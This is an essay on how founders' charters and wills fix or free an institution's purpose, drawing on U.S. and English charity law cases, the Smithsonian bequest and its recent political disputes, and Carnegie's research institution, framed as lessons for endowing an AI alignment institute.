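# Open-ended charters: founders who let trustees decide the purpose, and what that means for an alignment institute

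## How a founding document fixes or frees a purpose

A founder creates a charitable institution and states its purpose in a founding document, which may be a will, deed, letter or certificate. Some founders specify in detail how their money must be used, down to the town and the kind of recipient. Others state a broad aim and leave the rest to trustees, meaning the people who control the institution, including the directors of a nonprofit corporation. A detailed purpose can become outdated while the money keeps growing, but a broad one leaves more room for drift, in which the institution's work gradually moves away from what its founder wanted.

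The choice is hardest when events may redefine the problem the founder has in mind, as they may with AI alignment. Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as their developers or users intend, or according to good values, and the research it requires changes as the systems do. Anyone who endows an alignment institute, an independent nonprofit that does this research, must decide how much of today's understanding to write into a document that could govern the money for a century. Founders in science, medicine and education faced the same decision long before, with much the same legal tools.

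### The parts of the document

The charter of an invented malaria institute can illustrate the main parts of a founding document. The purpose clause is the legally binding statement of what the trustees may use the money for: "The Institute shall conduct research into the prevention of malaria." A power to modify lets the trustees change the purpose or the rules, usually by a stated vote: "The trustees may amend this purpose by a vote of three-quarters of their number." The steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie wrote such powers into several of his gifts. A successor purpose takes over when a stated event occurs, such as the achievement of the original aim: "Once malaria is extinct, the Institute shall study other diseases that mosquitoes carry."

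A founder's letter is a statement of wishes that accompanies a gift, for instance "I hope the trustees will begin with vaccines." Whether it binds anyone depends on its wording and on the law, and even a polite request may be binding. Samuel Tilden, a former governor of New York, wrote "I request" in his will when he asked his executors to obtain a charter for a library. In *Tilden v. Green*, the trial judge, Lawrence, read the request as a command that the executors could not refuse without violating their duty. Tilden's words were in the will itself, so a court might well treat a separate letter differently. Still, a founder who means only to advise would do better to add that the trustees may disregard the advice.

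### Five things a founder can fix or free

The end is the result the founder wants, and the means are the activities that trustees use to reach it. A founder can fix one and free the other, and can make separate decisions about the beneficiaries or place, the duration, and who may change the rest. For the malaria institute the choices might look like this:

| | Fixed | Free |
|---|---|---|
| End | Prevent malaria | Improve human health |
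| Means | Develop vaccines | Use any method the trustees think best |
| Beneficiaries or place | Children in Mozambique | People anywhere |
| Duration | Spend everything within 30 years | Spend at any pace |
| Who may change the others | Nobody, or only a unanimous board | A simple majority of trustees |

The law treats a charity's end differently from its means. Brody (2004), in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts*, explains that a court can use a doctrine called cy pres to replace a charitable end that has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful with a similar one, and that it needs less persuading to change the means. But the two are often hard to tell apart. If the founder had written "to develop a malaria vaccine", trustees who later preferred modified mosquitoes would have to argue that the vaccine was only a means of fighting malaria, and the wording would weaken their case.

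Naming a place in a charter causes similar trouble. Brody describes an Illinois hospital corporation whose founding articles gave its location as Carbondale. In 1961 the state's supreme court decided that the drafters had mentioned Carbondale only as the address of the corporation's office. The corporation's purpose was to run hospitals, and giving up one site did not violate that purpose. A founder who cared about Carbondale would have needed to name the city in the purpose clause.

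Even a limit on duration can fail if the founder doesn't say what should happen at the end. The $11 million Meyer Family Foundation was required to close after 50 years. Its three trustees proposed to close it on time by transferring all its assets to a new foundation, a corporation whose board they dominated. The Illinois attorney general objected that they were evading the limit and entrenching themselves, perhaps forever. In 2003, an appeals court sided with the trustees, two to one.

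The rules about who may change a founding document deserve as much care as the purpose it states. If a bare majority of trustees can rewrite the whole document, a specific purpose, such as developing vaccines or helping people in Mozambique, lasts only as long as most of the trustees agree with it.

### Trusts, corporations and enforcement

If a founder grants no power to modify an institution's purpose, its legal form determines how the purpose can be changed. In a charitable trust, trustees hold property for a stated purpose and must ask a court before changing it. In a nonprofit corporation, the articles of incorporation contain the purpose, and state statutes generally let the board amend them, so the board can usually change the purpose, at least for future activities. Some states require the board to notify the attorney general or go to court before a change as large as a new purpose.

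Lawyers disagree about how much loyalty a corporate board owes to the original mission. Some, including Daniel Kurtz, a former New York charity regulator, argue for a distinct "duty of obedience" to it. Brody is sceptical, because directors under such a duty might reasonably think it legally safer to carry on as before while the organisation decays. Brody suggests that a duty to keep the purpose current and useful might be better policy, and adds that founders already choose a degree of obedience when they choose between a trust and a corporation. That last point assumes that founders know the difference, and many probably don't.

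Someone also has to be able to enforce the trust in court. A private trust has individual beneficiaries who can sue when a trustee misuses their money. State attorneys general wrote in a letter, published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, that the ultimate beneficiary of a charitable trust is the public. The attorney general therefore sues on the public's behalf. Founders traditionally could not sue unless they had kept a right to take the property back. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute of 2000 that states may adopt, lets the founder of a charitable trust sue to enforce it.

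In California, trustees who lose a vote can sue their colleagues. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, decided by the state's supreme court in 1964, Traynor reasoned that a fellow trustee is better placed to notice misconduct than the attorney general, who may never hear of it or may find a lawsuit too burdensome unless the public harm is serious. Justice McComb dissented because he thought the legislature had given the task to the attorney general alone. The court later held in *Turner v. Victoria*, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2023), that a director who sues over a breach of charitable trust may continue the suit after the other directors remove her from the board. These protections only help if someone on the board objects. If the whole board favours a change and the attorney general lets it pass, few people are left to defend a fixed purpose.

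### Money given under an old purpose

The trustees in *Holt* were fighting over what a board may do with money it already holds. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths in Los Angeles since 1914. Osteopathy was then a separate medical profession that emphasised the muscles, the skeleton and manipulative treatment, though its graduates received the same licence as other doctors. In 1961 the board resolved to drop the word "osteopathic" from the college's name and to seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued. They alleged that the college held more than $1.5 million in trust for osteopathic education, some of it from donors the college had approached for that purpose.

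The attorney general had reviewed the plan and declined to act, reasoning that the change would not harm the public interest. Traynor called that test clearly incorrect. A charity may use its assets only for the purposes it received them for, even if another use would benefit the public.

The majority trustees could point to the articles, which said the college was to teach all branches of learning that pertained, or might come to pertain, to health. Traynor held that this clause justified teaching conventional medicine only so far as that teaching helped to train osteopaths because, if the complaint was true, the purpose was to run an osteopathic college. The court was deciding only whether the case could go to trial, so it never found that the trustees had broken their trust. The reasoning still matters to anyone who drafts a charter, because a broad list of subjects did not broaden the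 kind of institution named at the start of the sentence.

Kaus (1977), in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, applied the principle to a sympathetic case. A Catholic nonprofit had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 it leased the building to a hospital company for 25 years, at a minimum rent that rose to $1 million a year, and planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for the poor. Its articles mentioned medical treatment of every kind and acts of Christian charity, which plainly covered clinics. The California appeals court accepted this and assumed the clinics would be a desirable use of the money, but held that the corporation had to keep running a hospital, whatever else it did.

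Kaus drew partly on the articles, beginning with the word "Hospital" in the corporation's name, and partly on the corporation's conduct. It had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, described itself to the tax authorities as a hospital business, and raised money from the public for hospital purposes. Trustees can thus narrow a fairly broad purpose clause by what they do and what they tell donors, even without a vote.

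The nuns' articles also contained something close to a successor purpose. A 1946 amendment named three other hospitals, in order, and then the Archbishop of Los Angeles to inherit the assets if the corporation dissolved or abandoned its work. Kaus wrote that the corporation would lose its assets to those successors if it gave up the hospital. A clause like that transfers the assets to other organizations, whereas a successor purpose in the strict sense would have let the same trustees carry on with new work.

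Neither case depended on a formal amendment of the purpose clause, but California's rule for such amendments is just as strict. Under section 5820, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* as of January 2026, amending a corporation's articles does not by itself lift any limit that a trust places on the corporation's property. A board can ask the attorney general for a ruling on whether he or she may oppose the change. In practice, a charity that changes its purpose can use new gifts for the new purpose but must keep using its old endowment for the old one.

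Other states have reached similar results. In a 1986 Massachusetts case, the court rejected the attorney general's argument that a hospital corporation could not adopt new purposes, but accepted that the hospital could not spend its earlier gifts on them, even gifts with no explicit restriction. The judges observed that people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect a later board to take up vivisection. Brody sets out a case for more latitude. Donors who want restrictions can write them, and donors who give for general purposes should expect a charity to adapt. Income that a charity earns itself does not involve a donor's expectations.

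The animal home is an extreme case, and Brody would reserve closer oversight for changes that large. A founder has a simpler option, because trustees may alter a restriction through whatever process the terms of the gift set out. A founder who wants trustees to be free to change the purpose should therefore include the power to modify it in those terms, since a power the board acquires later may not apply to money already given.

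### How vague a purpose may be

A founder can free trustees by saying little about the purpose, but the law sets a minimum. The classic example is the English case *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*. According to the law report, Ann Cracherode made a will in 1801 that left the remainder of her personal estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her relatives sued for the money. The bishop did not claim it for himself.

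In *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* (1804), Sir William Grant held the gift void, and Lord Eldon upheld the result on appeal the next year. Grant reasoned that a power to dispose of property without any control is ownership, and the bishop, as a trustee, could not be the owner. Yet no court could have said what would count as a misuse of the fund, since almost anything might be benevolent or liberal. The property therefore belonged to the family. Charitable purposes were an exception, because a court or the Crown could direct how trustees should apply the money. A gift for "charity", however general, would have survived, but this one failed because "benevolence and liberality" included purposes that the law didn't count as charity.

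The trap still existed in 1944, when the House of Lords considered a will that left money to "charitable institution or institutions or other charitable or benevolent objects in England", as the executors should select. In *Chichester Diocesan Foundation v Simpson and Others*, Simon found the gift void for uncertainty because of the words "or benevolent". A drafter who stays within the legal category of charity can still make a purpose nearly as broad as the category itself. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Amending California Nonprofit Articles of Incorporation* suggests stating the purpose only as charitable, educational and scientific within the meaning of federal tax law, which might cover anything the corporation later takes up.

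Tilden used almost the same three adjectives, and his gift failed. He was an accomplished corporate lawyer who died in August 1886 and left about $5 million for public purposes. The thirty-fifth clause of his will asked his executors to have the legislature incorporate a Tilden Trust, with the capacity to run a free library and reading room in New York City and to promote other scientific and educational objects that the executors might designate. They could give the trust the rest of his estate, or as much of it as they thought expedient. If they thought it inexpedient to give the trust anything, they could choose whatever charitable, educational and scientific purposes would make the money "most wisely and substantially beneficial to the interests of mankind".

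As Tilden seems to have hoped, the executors confined the corporation to the library, got their charter in March 1887 and transferred the property a month later. Tilden's closest relatives stood to inherit if the clause was void. Van Brunt, in *Tilden v. Green*, counted one sister, two nephews and four nieces. One of the nephews sued, even though another clause disinherited anyone who contested the will.

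Everyone agreed that New York had not kept the English exception for charities. The state had repealed the British statutes in 1788 and expected charity to run through corporations chartered by the legislature, so Tilden's trust had to meet the same requirements as a private one. Lawrence thought it could, because he read the clause as making two separate gifts, one to the library and a vaguer one in reserve, and the library's gift would be valid even if the other was not. An intermediate court reversed him in 1889, and in October 1891 the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, struck the clause down.

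In *An Examination of the Decision in Tilden v. Green*, the lawyer R. C. McMurtrie set out the majority's grounds to attack them: that a trust needs a definite beneficiary who can demand its enforcement, that New York had no doctrine to rescue a charity without one, and that an open-ended power of choice replaces the dead man's wishes with the executors'. McMurtrie replied that trustees are only machinery, that the real beneficiaries are the people the money will help, and that courts had long been able to supervise a trustee's discretion. He also cited the Sailors' Snug Harbor case, in which the gift had likewise depended on a corporation the legislature had yet to create.

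The majority had distinguished that case because the founder there had directed his executors to seek the charter, while Tilden had left the matter to his executors' discretion. McMurtrie thought the distinction was weak, and as a matter of policy he was probably right. But it does show that the fault was in the drafting. Tilden could very likely have let trustees decide everything about how to run the library. He went further and let the executors decide whether the library should get anything, so the library had no right to demand the money.

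While the last appeal was pending, the Tilden Trust paid one heir $975,000 to give up her claim, and in March 1892 it settled with the others. It was left with property worth about $2 million, and roughly $3 million that Tilden had intended for the public went elsewhere. The remainder was too small for a complete library, and in 1895 the trust merged with the Astor and Lenox libraries to form the New York Public Library. The legislature had already reversed the rule in an 1893 statute, under which a charitable gift in New York no longer fails because its beneficiaries are indefinite. The trustee takes title, a court steps in if the founder named no trustee, and the attorney general represents the beneficiaries.

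## Smithson's bequest to the United States, 1826 to 2026

James Smithson, an English chemist and mineralogist, never visited the United States. In October 1826 he signed a will that left the income from his fortune to a nephew and the fortune itself to any children the nephew might have. If there were none, everything would go to the United States, "to found at Washington, under the name of the Smithsonian Institution ...". Smithson died in 1829. His nephew died in Pisa in 1835 without children, and that December Congress learned of the bequest, worth about £100,000.

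Smithson specified only a name, a city and a very broad purpose for the establishment. He did not say whether it should be a university, a museum or something new, who should govern it, or whether anyone could change the plan later. He also combined two aims that compete for money, since a laboratory mainly increases knowledge and a school mainly diffuses it, and he did not say how to divide the income between them. Andrew Carnegie later used a similar phrase, "advancement and diffusion of knowledge", but he chose his own trustees.

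There is little other evidence of what Smithson wanted. In *James Smithson and His Bequest*, which the institution published in 1880, Rhees reports that Smithson had once planned to leave his money to the Royal Society to promote science. He apparently gave up the idea after the society's council turned down one of his papers. The earlier plan suggests that he cared most about research. But Rhees thought the quarrel had also led him to broaden his aim and look for a trustee with fewer traditions, so the plan is weak evidence of what he wanted in the end.

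### Getting the money and nearly losing it

Congress first had to decide whether to accept the bequest. Senator William Preston of South Carolina thought it had no power to do so, and complained that the gift was "too cheap a way of conferring immortality" on a foreigner. John Calhoun, from the same state, thought it was beneath the country's dignity to accept such presents. Benjamin Leigh of Virginia answered that the United States would hold the money only as a trustee and could never treat it as revenue. The Senate voted 31 to 7 to accept, and an act of July 1836 pledged the faith of the United States to Smithson's purpose.

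Richard Rush, a former minister to Britain, sued for the legacy in the Court of Chancery in London. More than 800 cases were waiting there, but he won in under two years. The Crown's lawyers dropped their opposition at once. Smithson's purpose, unlike the one in the Bishop of Durham's case, was recognisably charitable. Rush shipped the proceeds home as gold sovereigns, which the mint in Philadelphia recoined into $508,318.46.

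Congress had already told the Treasury to put the money into state bonds, in a section added without debate to the 1838 appropriation for the military academy at West Point. According to Rhees, the Treasury bought $500,000 of Arkansas bonds from a single dealer, and later $38,000 more, along with $82,000 from Illinois, Ohio and Michigan. Nearly nine-tenths of the portfolio was debt of Arkansas, a frontier state that soon stopped paying interest. In 1841 Congress redirected new income into federal bonds. President Tyler said he was confident that the fund would not shrink even if the state bonds lost value, but for several years this was only his opinion.

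### A decade of proposals

The will was so open that almost anyone with a scheme for improving the country could claim to be carrying it out. President Van Buren asked several scholars for advice in 1838, and most of the early replies described a university. Francis Wayland, president of Brown, wanted one that taught Latin, Greek, Hebrew and many other subjects. Thomas Cooper of South Carolina wanted one for graduates only, with advanced mathematics and science and no Latin or Greek. Some senators had assumed since 1836 that Smithson meant a university, although John Davis of Massachusetts pointed out that the word was not in the will. Asher Robbins of Rhode Island proposed a new kind of scientific and literary institution that would train the mind further than ordinary colleges did. The Senate shelved his plan in February 1839 by 20 votes to 15.

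Former president John Quincy Adams, who chaired the House committees on the bequest, opposed any kind of school. He thought a nation should educate its own children and not use "a stranger's munificence" for it. He wanted to spend seven years' income on an astronomical observatory, because the country lacked one and a great one would impress the learned world. Robbins replied that owing an observatory to foreign charity would hardly suit the nation's dignity. Rhees thought Adams inconsistent for being too proud to educate Americans with Smithson's money but willing to buy them telescopes with it. Adams backed no other plan even after the government had provided for astronomical observations itself. But his persistence protected the fund from hasty schemes, and he did more than anyone to get Congress to accept the bequest.

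Charles Fleischmann sent Congress detailed estimates for an agricultural school and farm, and Rush wanted grounds for growing seeds and plants to distribute, along with lectures and a printing press. Senator Benjamin Tappan of Ohio adopted part of these plans in an 1844 bill under which the institution's superintendent would also have been professor of agriculture and horticulture. Robert Dale Owen, a social reformer who represented Indiana in the House, preferred to train teachers for the common schools because he thought they reached far more people than scholars did. Adams said he would rather see the money in the Potomac than spent on education, and the House struck the teacher-training school from Owen's bill.

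The museum grew out of an attempt by members of the National Institute, a scientific society in Washington, to gain control of the bequest. In 1841 Senator Lewis Linn of Missouri introduced a bill under which the society would nominate the superintendent and six professors and supervise the government's collections of art and natural history. Preston, who had opposed taking the money at all, then offered a version that would have put the society's officers on the managing board, but neither bill passed.

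Senator Rufus Choate of Massachusetts led the campaign for a great national library, and George Perkins Marsh, a congressman from Vermont, made the fullest case for it in the House in April 1846. Marsh calculated in *Speech of Mr. Marsh, of Vermont* that $10,000 a year would buy about 4,000 volumes, so Washington would need more than seventy years to match the 300,000 held by the University of Göttingen. The Library of Congress had about 40,000 volumes, probably fewer than fifty of them in German. Marsh answered the objection that books only diffuse knowledge by saying that scholars make new knowledge out of old, and so need the old collected first. He had little patience with the alternative, experiments, which he called "but the dry bones of science".

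Marsh also addressed how to read a broad purpose. Some members argued that Congress should infer Smithson's wishes from his own pursuits and spend the money on sciences like chemistry. Marsh thought this insulted Smithson. He reasoned that an enthusiast who wanted to limit his gift to his own interests would have said so, and that Smithson had presumably left the limit out on purpose. This seems right as a rule for interpreting founders, although it also undercuts Marsh's wish to spend the entire income on books for a generation.

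Support for original research came mostly from outside Congress. Walter Johnson, a scientist, proposed an institution for experiments in physical science and the study of the country's natural resources. Other petitioners asked for prizes for original essays or a network of weather observers across the Union. None of these proposals had a champion like Adams or Choate, but they came closest to what the Smithsonian did in its first years.

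### What the Act of 1846 settled

The House replaced Owen's bill with a substitute, which the Senate passed on the last day of the session. *An Act to establish the "Smithsonian Institution"* dealt first with the lost investment by treating the original bequest, valued at $515,169, as a loan to the Treasury at 6 per cent from September 1838. Taxpayers therefore took the risk on the bonds. The institution received $242,129 in back interest for its building and other initial costs, then about $30,900 a year. It could spend only the interest.

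The Act gave control to fifteen regents: the Vice President, the Chief Justice, the mayor of Washington, three senators, three representatives, and six citizens whom Congress would elect by joint resolution. The regents would choose a secretary to run the institution. The regents also had to put up a building with rooms for natural history, a chemical laboratory, a library, an art gallery and lectures, which gave most of the factions a room. They had to take in the government's specimens as space allowed. The Act also provided an annual sum for the library "not exceeding an average of" $25,000, which was two and a half times the figure in the bill that Marsh had defended and about four-fifths of the income.

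Two later sections mattered more in the end. Section 9 let the regents spend any interest that the Act had not assigned, or did not require for its purposes, as "they shall deem best suited for the promotion of the purpose of the testator", whatever the rest of the Act said. Section 11 let Congress alter or repeal any part of the Act. Smithson had delegated his purpose to a nation, and Congress then delegated most of the choices to a board but kept the power to change the board's instructions, though the Act claimed no power to change the will itself.

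### Joseph Henry's Programme

In December 1846 the regents elected Joseph Henry, a Princeton physicist known for his work on electromagnetism, as the first secretary. His ally on the board was the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache. *Scientists and Scientific Organizations in Mid-Century America* (National Academies Press) describes the two as dominating the early institution. A year later the regents provisionally adopted Henry's *Programme of Organization*, which presented its plan of work as deductions from Smithson's sentence.

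Henry reasoned that the bequest was for the benefit of mankind and that the government merely administered it, so the Smithsonian was not a national establishment. He insisted on distinguishing increasing knowledge, which meant adding new truths, from diffusing it, which meant spreading knowledge "thus increased". He held that every branch of knowledge had a claim, because Smithson had named no subject, and that unnecessary spending on local objects would pervert the trust, because Smithson had written "among men". The fund was small, so Henry wanted it to pay for work that existing American institutions could not do, or could not do as well. He also wanted the regents to be able to abandon any part of the plan without sacrificing the money.

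Research and publication follow fairly directly from these premises. To increase knowledge, the institution would reward scholars for original papers and pay for specific investigations. To diffuse it, the institution would print reports on the progress of each field and treatises on subjects of general interest, because printed volumes can reach people who would never visit a reading room in Washington. The first volume of the *Smithsonian Contributions to Knowledge*, in 1848, was a survey of ancient mounds in the Mississippi Valley, which suggests that Henry, a physicist, took "all branches" to include fields far from his own. He also organised the network of weather observers that petitioners had asked Congress for.

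The library and museum did not fit this reasoning well, and Henry included them because the Act required them. Early in 1847 the regents had compromised by splitting the income equally between research, publications and lectures on one side and the library and collections on the other. They appointed Charles Jewett, the librarian at Brown, as an assistant secretary, and he intended to build the national library that Choate, now a regent, had argued for in the Senate.

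By 1854 Henry wanted to end the fixed, equal division, and Jewett criticised his management to a committee of the regents. Choate's side could argue that Congress expected the library to be the main work, since it had heard a dozen schemes and singled out the library for as much as $25,000 a year. But the Act's phrase "not exceeding" set a maximum and no minimum, and section 9 left the remainder to the regents' judgement. A second quarrel was over whether Henry could dismiss Jewett, since the Act said that the regents could remove the institution's officers. The regents resolved that the secretary could also remove his own assistants, and Henry dismissed Jewett in July 1854. In January 1855 the regents ended the equal division, and Choate resigned from the board. Congress investigated and let the decision stand. In 1866 most of the books went to the Library of Congress.

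Henry had read the will closely, but he had also added to it. The will does distinguish between increase and diffusion, and his opponents tended to blur the two. Marsh was right that researchers need books, but supplying books is only a precondition for new knowledge, and a laboratory or an expedition comes closer to what "increase" ordinarily means. Henry's reading of "among men" as all mankind is also natural, since an Englishman who lived mostly in France and Germany is unlikely to have been thinking mainly of the residents of Washington.

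The weak point in Henry's reading is the phrase "thus increased", which isn't in the will. Smithson asked for the diffusion of knowledge and didn't limit it to new knowledge. Owen's teachers, spreading arithmetic and geography that every educated person already knew, would have satisfied his wording. Today in Science History reproduces an 1854 article that gives the purpose as "the increase of knowledge, and the diffusion of that increase", so Henry's reading evidently had supporters. The will also doesn't contain the rule about doing what nobody else can do, though that rule is good advice for almost any foundation.

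So Henry, with the regents' consent, replaced Congress's compromise and made Smithson's broad purpose specific. Nothing in his plan contradicted the will, but Jewett could have written an equally faithful programme with a library at its centre. Because the will's wording was so broad, the regents' choice of a first secretary probably decided more than the wording did.

Even then the decision didn't last. Henry tried to keep the museum from using up the income from Smithson's bequest, and from the late 1850s Congress paid for the care of the government's collections. Henry worried that annual requests for money would draw the institution into politics. After his death the museum kept growing on public funds. The institution now runs museums, research centres and a zoo that Smithson's half-million dollars could never have supported, and Congress supplies more than half of its budget.

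### When the trustee is a government

Marsh had asked in 1846 whether a party might abuse the institution for its own ends and turn it into another source of patronage for the executive. The question arose again on 27 March 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an order on the teaching of American history. *Executive Order 14253* (White House, 2025) said the Smithsonian had come under "a divisive, race-centered ideology" and aimed to make it a symbol of "American greatness".

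The order worked through the structure that Congress had built. It directed the Vice President to act through his seat on the Board of Regents, including by "seeking to remove improper ideology" from the museums. It directed him and the budget director to work with Congress on appropriations that would bar spending on exhibits that "degrade shared American values", and it directed him to seek new citizen regents committed to the policy. The board now has nine citizen regents, and Congress still appoints them by joint resolution, which the president signs. The order did not claim that the president himself could direct the secretary or the curators.

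Trump came closer to that claim at the end of May, when he announced on social media that he had fired Kim Sajet, the director of the National Portrait Gallery. Sajet kept coming to work. On 9 June the Smithsonian issued a statement describing itself as an independent entity, governed by the regents and managed by the secretary, the historian Lonnie Bunch. ArtDependence's *Smithsonian says in a Statement* (2025) reprinted it under a headline that only the secretary can hire or fire. The regents had taken much the same view of the secretary's powers when Henry dismissed Jewett.

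The regents also made concessions. Kansas Public Radio's *Smithsonian board to keep institution 'free from political or partisan influence'* (2025) reports that they told Bunch to set out expectations for museum content, to give directors reasonable time for any changes needed to make it "unbiased", and to report back. Sajet resigned within days. The outcome allowed the regents to say they had defended the secretary's authority and the White House to say the content review it wanted had begun.

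In August the White House started its own review. Its *Letter to the Smithsonian* (2025) asked eight museums for wall texts, exhibition plans, curatorial manuals and internal messages about how they chose exhibits, with some material due in 30 days and the rest in 75. Within 120 days the museums were to begin "content corrections", replacing "divisive or ideologically driven language" with unifying and historically accurate descriptions. The letter said the White House did not wish to interfere with curators' daily work, which is hard to reconcile with a timetable for rewriting their labels. According to Fortune (2025), the Smithsonian reaffirmed its commitment to "the accurate, factual presentation of history" and promised to keep working constructively with the White House, Congress and the regents.

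On 4 July 2026 the White House published a 162-page report on one of the eight, the National Museum of American History. It accused the museum of "institutional capture by a radical, activist ideology", according to NPR's *Smithsonian chief emphasizes 'accuracy and integrity' after White House report* (2026). Bunch wrote to his staff that there was always room for improvement but that the report did not fairly characterise the museum's work. The museum's director, Anthea Hartig, told Congress much the same.

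Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14416, on 24 July (Federal Register, 2026). *Restoring Trust in the Smithsonian Institution* (White House, 2026) declares that the leaders of the Smithsonian and the museum "cannot be trusted" to tell America's story, and directs several officials to use "any and all available authorities" to correct the problems. The most concrete instruction was to put up signs on the pavements outside, warning visitors about the exhibits. The Smithsonian operates outside the executive branch, and museum directors report to its secretary (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The president could order the signs because the National Park Service maintains the pavement, but he had no comparable authority over the labels indoors.

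The will does little to settle this dispute, because both sides say they want accurate history and a purpose clause about "knowledge" favours neither. Henry read the bequest as a gift to mankind, with the government as mere trustee. That reading would favour the curators, since it is hard to reconcile with a directive to celebrate American exceptionalism. But it protects Smithson's own fund better than it protects the museums that Congress built and pays for, because Congress can attach conditions to its own money. It is also unclear who would make the argument in court, since the trustee is the United States, whose attorney general serves the president.

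In its letter under the July order, the Department of the Interior wrote of restoring the Smithsonian to "the mission originally entrusted to it by Congress and the American people", although Smithson had written that mission twenty years before Congress acted on it.

The pressure on money and staff has since increased. In September, the Interior Department threatened to end federal agencies' cooperation in curating and funding exhibits unless the museums made changes, according to ABC News' *Outgoing Secretary Lonnie Bunch affirms Smithsonian's commitment to telling 'full' American story* (2026). Bunch announced his retirement the same month and leaves at the end of December. At least one prominent museum has apparently kept much of its content so far. Shanita Brackett, whom the Smithsonian named director of the National Museum of African American History and Culture on 3 December, had said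 earlier in the year that "We have not changed any exhibitions", according to Inquisitr's *Smithsonian names Shanita Brackett director of African American history museum* (2026).

SEJ's *Smithsonian Leadership Changes Give Trump An Opening For Control* (2026) presents the succession as Trump's best chance yet to influence the institution. The regents choose the secretary, as they did with Henry, and the Vice President has one of their seventeen votes.

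## Carnegie's research institution and peace endowment

In the summer of 1901 Andrew Carnegie, who had just sold his steel company, considered funding the national university that George Washington had wanted in the capital. He dropped the idea because he feared it would weaken the country's existing universities. That December, according to Carnegie Science (the institution's current name), he announced a gift of $10 million in steel bonds for research instead. Like Smithson, he hoped to increase knowledge and expected other people to work out how. But he wrote a deed of several pages rather than a sentence, chose the first trustees himself, and told their successors how far they could depart from his instructions.

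### Six aims and a last clause

The deed, which the Carnegie Institution of Washington's *Year Book No. 1* (1903) reproduces, founded an institution to encourage "investigation, research, and discovery" in the broadest manner and to apply knowledge to the improvement of mankind. It then listed six aims:

1. to promote original research;
2. to find "the exceptional man" in any field, inside or outside the schools, and let him make his special work his life's work;
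3. to increase facilities for higher education;
4. to make universities more efficient by adding to their facilities and helping their teachers;
5. to help students in Washington use the government's museums, libraries and laboratories;
6. to publish scientific results promptly.

Carnegie described these objects as the most important "in our day". In the last clause he let two-thirds of the trustees modify "the conditions and regulations under which the funds may be dispensed", so that the money would always suit the times. Any change had to fit his purposes as the deed expressed them, and the income had to go to objects "kindred to those named". His chief purpose was to secure for the United States, if possible, leadership in discovery and in the use of new forces for the benefit of man.

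The trustees could change the conditions on which they spent the money, but they could not turn a research institution into something unrelated. A new science would obviously be kindred to the named objects, and a hospital that did no research probably wouldn't be. The statement of a chief purpose helps with cases in between, because trustees can ask whether a proposal would lead to discoveries. The threshold for a change was also fairly high, since two-thirds "of their number" meant 18 of the 27 trustees, however many came to the meeting.

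Carnegie read the deed to the trustees on 29 January 1902 and told them that this clause was its most important part. He had taken most of it from the deed of his trust for the Scottish universities, and the objections to it seem to have come from that trust's committee rather than from the men in front of him. The committee's chairman had been unsure about accepting so much responsibility, and several members had thought the clause too liberal, including Arthur Balfour, who became Britain's prime minister later that year. Carnegie said he had replied that it was hard enough to find men who could legislate for their own generation, and had asked Balfour whether he knew of any "wise enough to legislate for the next generation". Balfour admitted that he didn't, and called the clause "the wisest provision I have ever heard of in a trust deed".

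The year book gives only Carnegie's version of this conversation, and he told it to recommend the clause. He argued, reasonably, that founders can't foresee the next generation's problems and so shouldn't try to bind that generation in detail. But his reply did not address the committee's worries about whether trustees with this much freedom would use it well and who would take the blame if they didn't.

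The trustees soon found the District of Columbia's corporation law too limiting and asked Congress for a charter. The Act of April 1904, printed in the Carnegie Institution of Washington's *Year Book No. 6* (1908), kept the power to modify and the word "kindred". It left out the two-thirds vote, the exceptional man, the goal of American leadership, and the seats that the deed had given to the President of the United States, the president of the Senate and the Speaker of the House. Without those seats, the institution avoided a board like the one that still governs the Smithsonian. By the reasoning in the California hospital case, the deed's two-thirds rule might still have bound the original $10 million.

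### From exceptional men to departments

In December 1901 Carnegie wrote that his new research institution would look for "the geniuses of the Republic" and give them harder questions to work on. By the end of 1903 it had received 1,042 applications in 33 fields. The trustees had appointed 18 advisory committees of specialists to tell them what each discipline needed, and eight of those specialists later got money for their own favourite projects.

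At first the institution supported both individuals and large projects. Madsen (1969), in *Daniel Coit Gilman at the Carnegie Institution of Washington*, describes the first group of 25 research assistants, among whom the trustees hoped to find exceptional men. Each assistant received up to $1,000 for the first year and worked under an established investigator, who was supposed to identify those who deserved further support. The institution also gave grants of a few thousand dollars to professors around the country.

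The second president, the mathematician Robert Woodward, thought these small grants were inefficient and hard to check. He preferred long-term support for a few proven researchers, such as the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who would answer to the institution and not to their universities. Above all, he wanted the institution to have its own departments. The trustees were slow to agree, but he went ahead, and the number of active grants fell from 75 in 1905 to 32 in 1909, according to Carnegie Science. Later presidents ended outside grants.

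The institution spent far more on large projects than on small ones. In 1907 it allotted about $520,000 to departments and other large projects, and about $80,000 to minor grants, research associates and assistants. For 1914 the trustees voted $689,645 for the departments and $94,900 for minor grants (Carnegie Institution of Washington, 1913). John Shaw Billings, who chaired the board for most of this period, had also firmly opposed scattering the income over many small projects. In *The Carnegie Institution of Washington*, John Merriam, Woodward's successor, gave a scientific reason for favoring large projects. He argued that many important problems had become so complicated that only groups of people working together could study them effectively.

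This arguably abandoned part of the second aim. Carnegie had wanted to search for talent everywhere, including outside the schools, and a department with a permanent staff does little searching. But a department could still back one person on a large scale. In 1904 Charles Walcott, the board's secretary, reportedly wrote to Carnegie that George Ellery Hale was "an exceptional man", and the institution built Hale the Mount Wilson Observatory. The aims that did fade were the three about universities and students. Woodward described the institution as "a university in which there are no students".

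The trustees probably did not need the power to modify for any of this. Another part of the deed gave them "the fullest power and discretion" in spending the income on the listed objects and did not require them to fund every one. Unlike later boards, they could also see what the founder thought. In December 1907 Carnegie wrote that he was "perfectly satisfied" and added $2 million, and in 1911 he gave another $10 million. His letter and gifts are strong evidence that he accepted the change of method.

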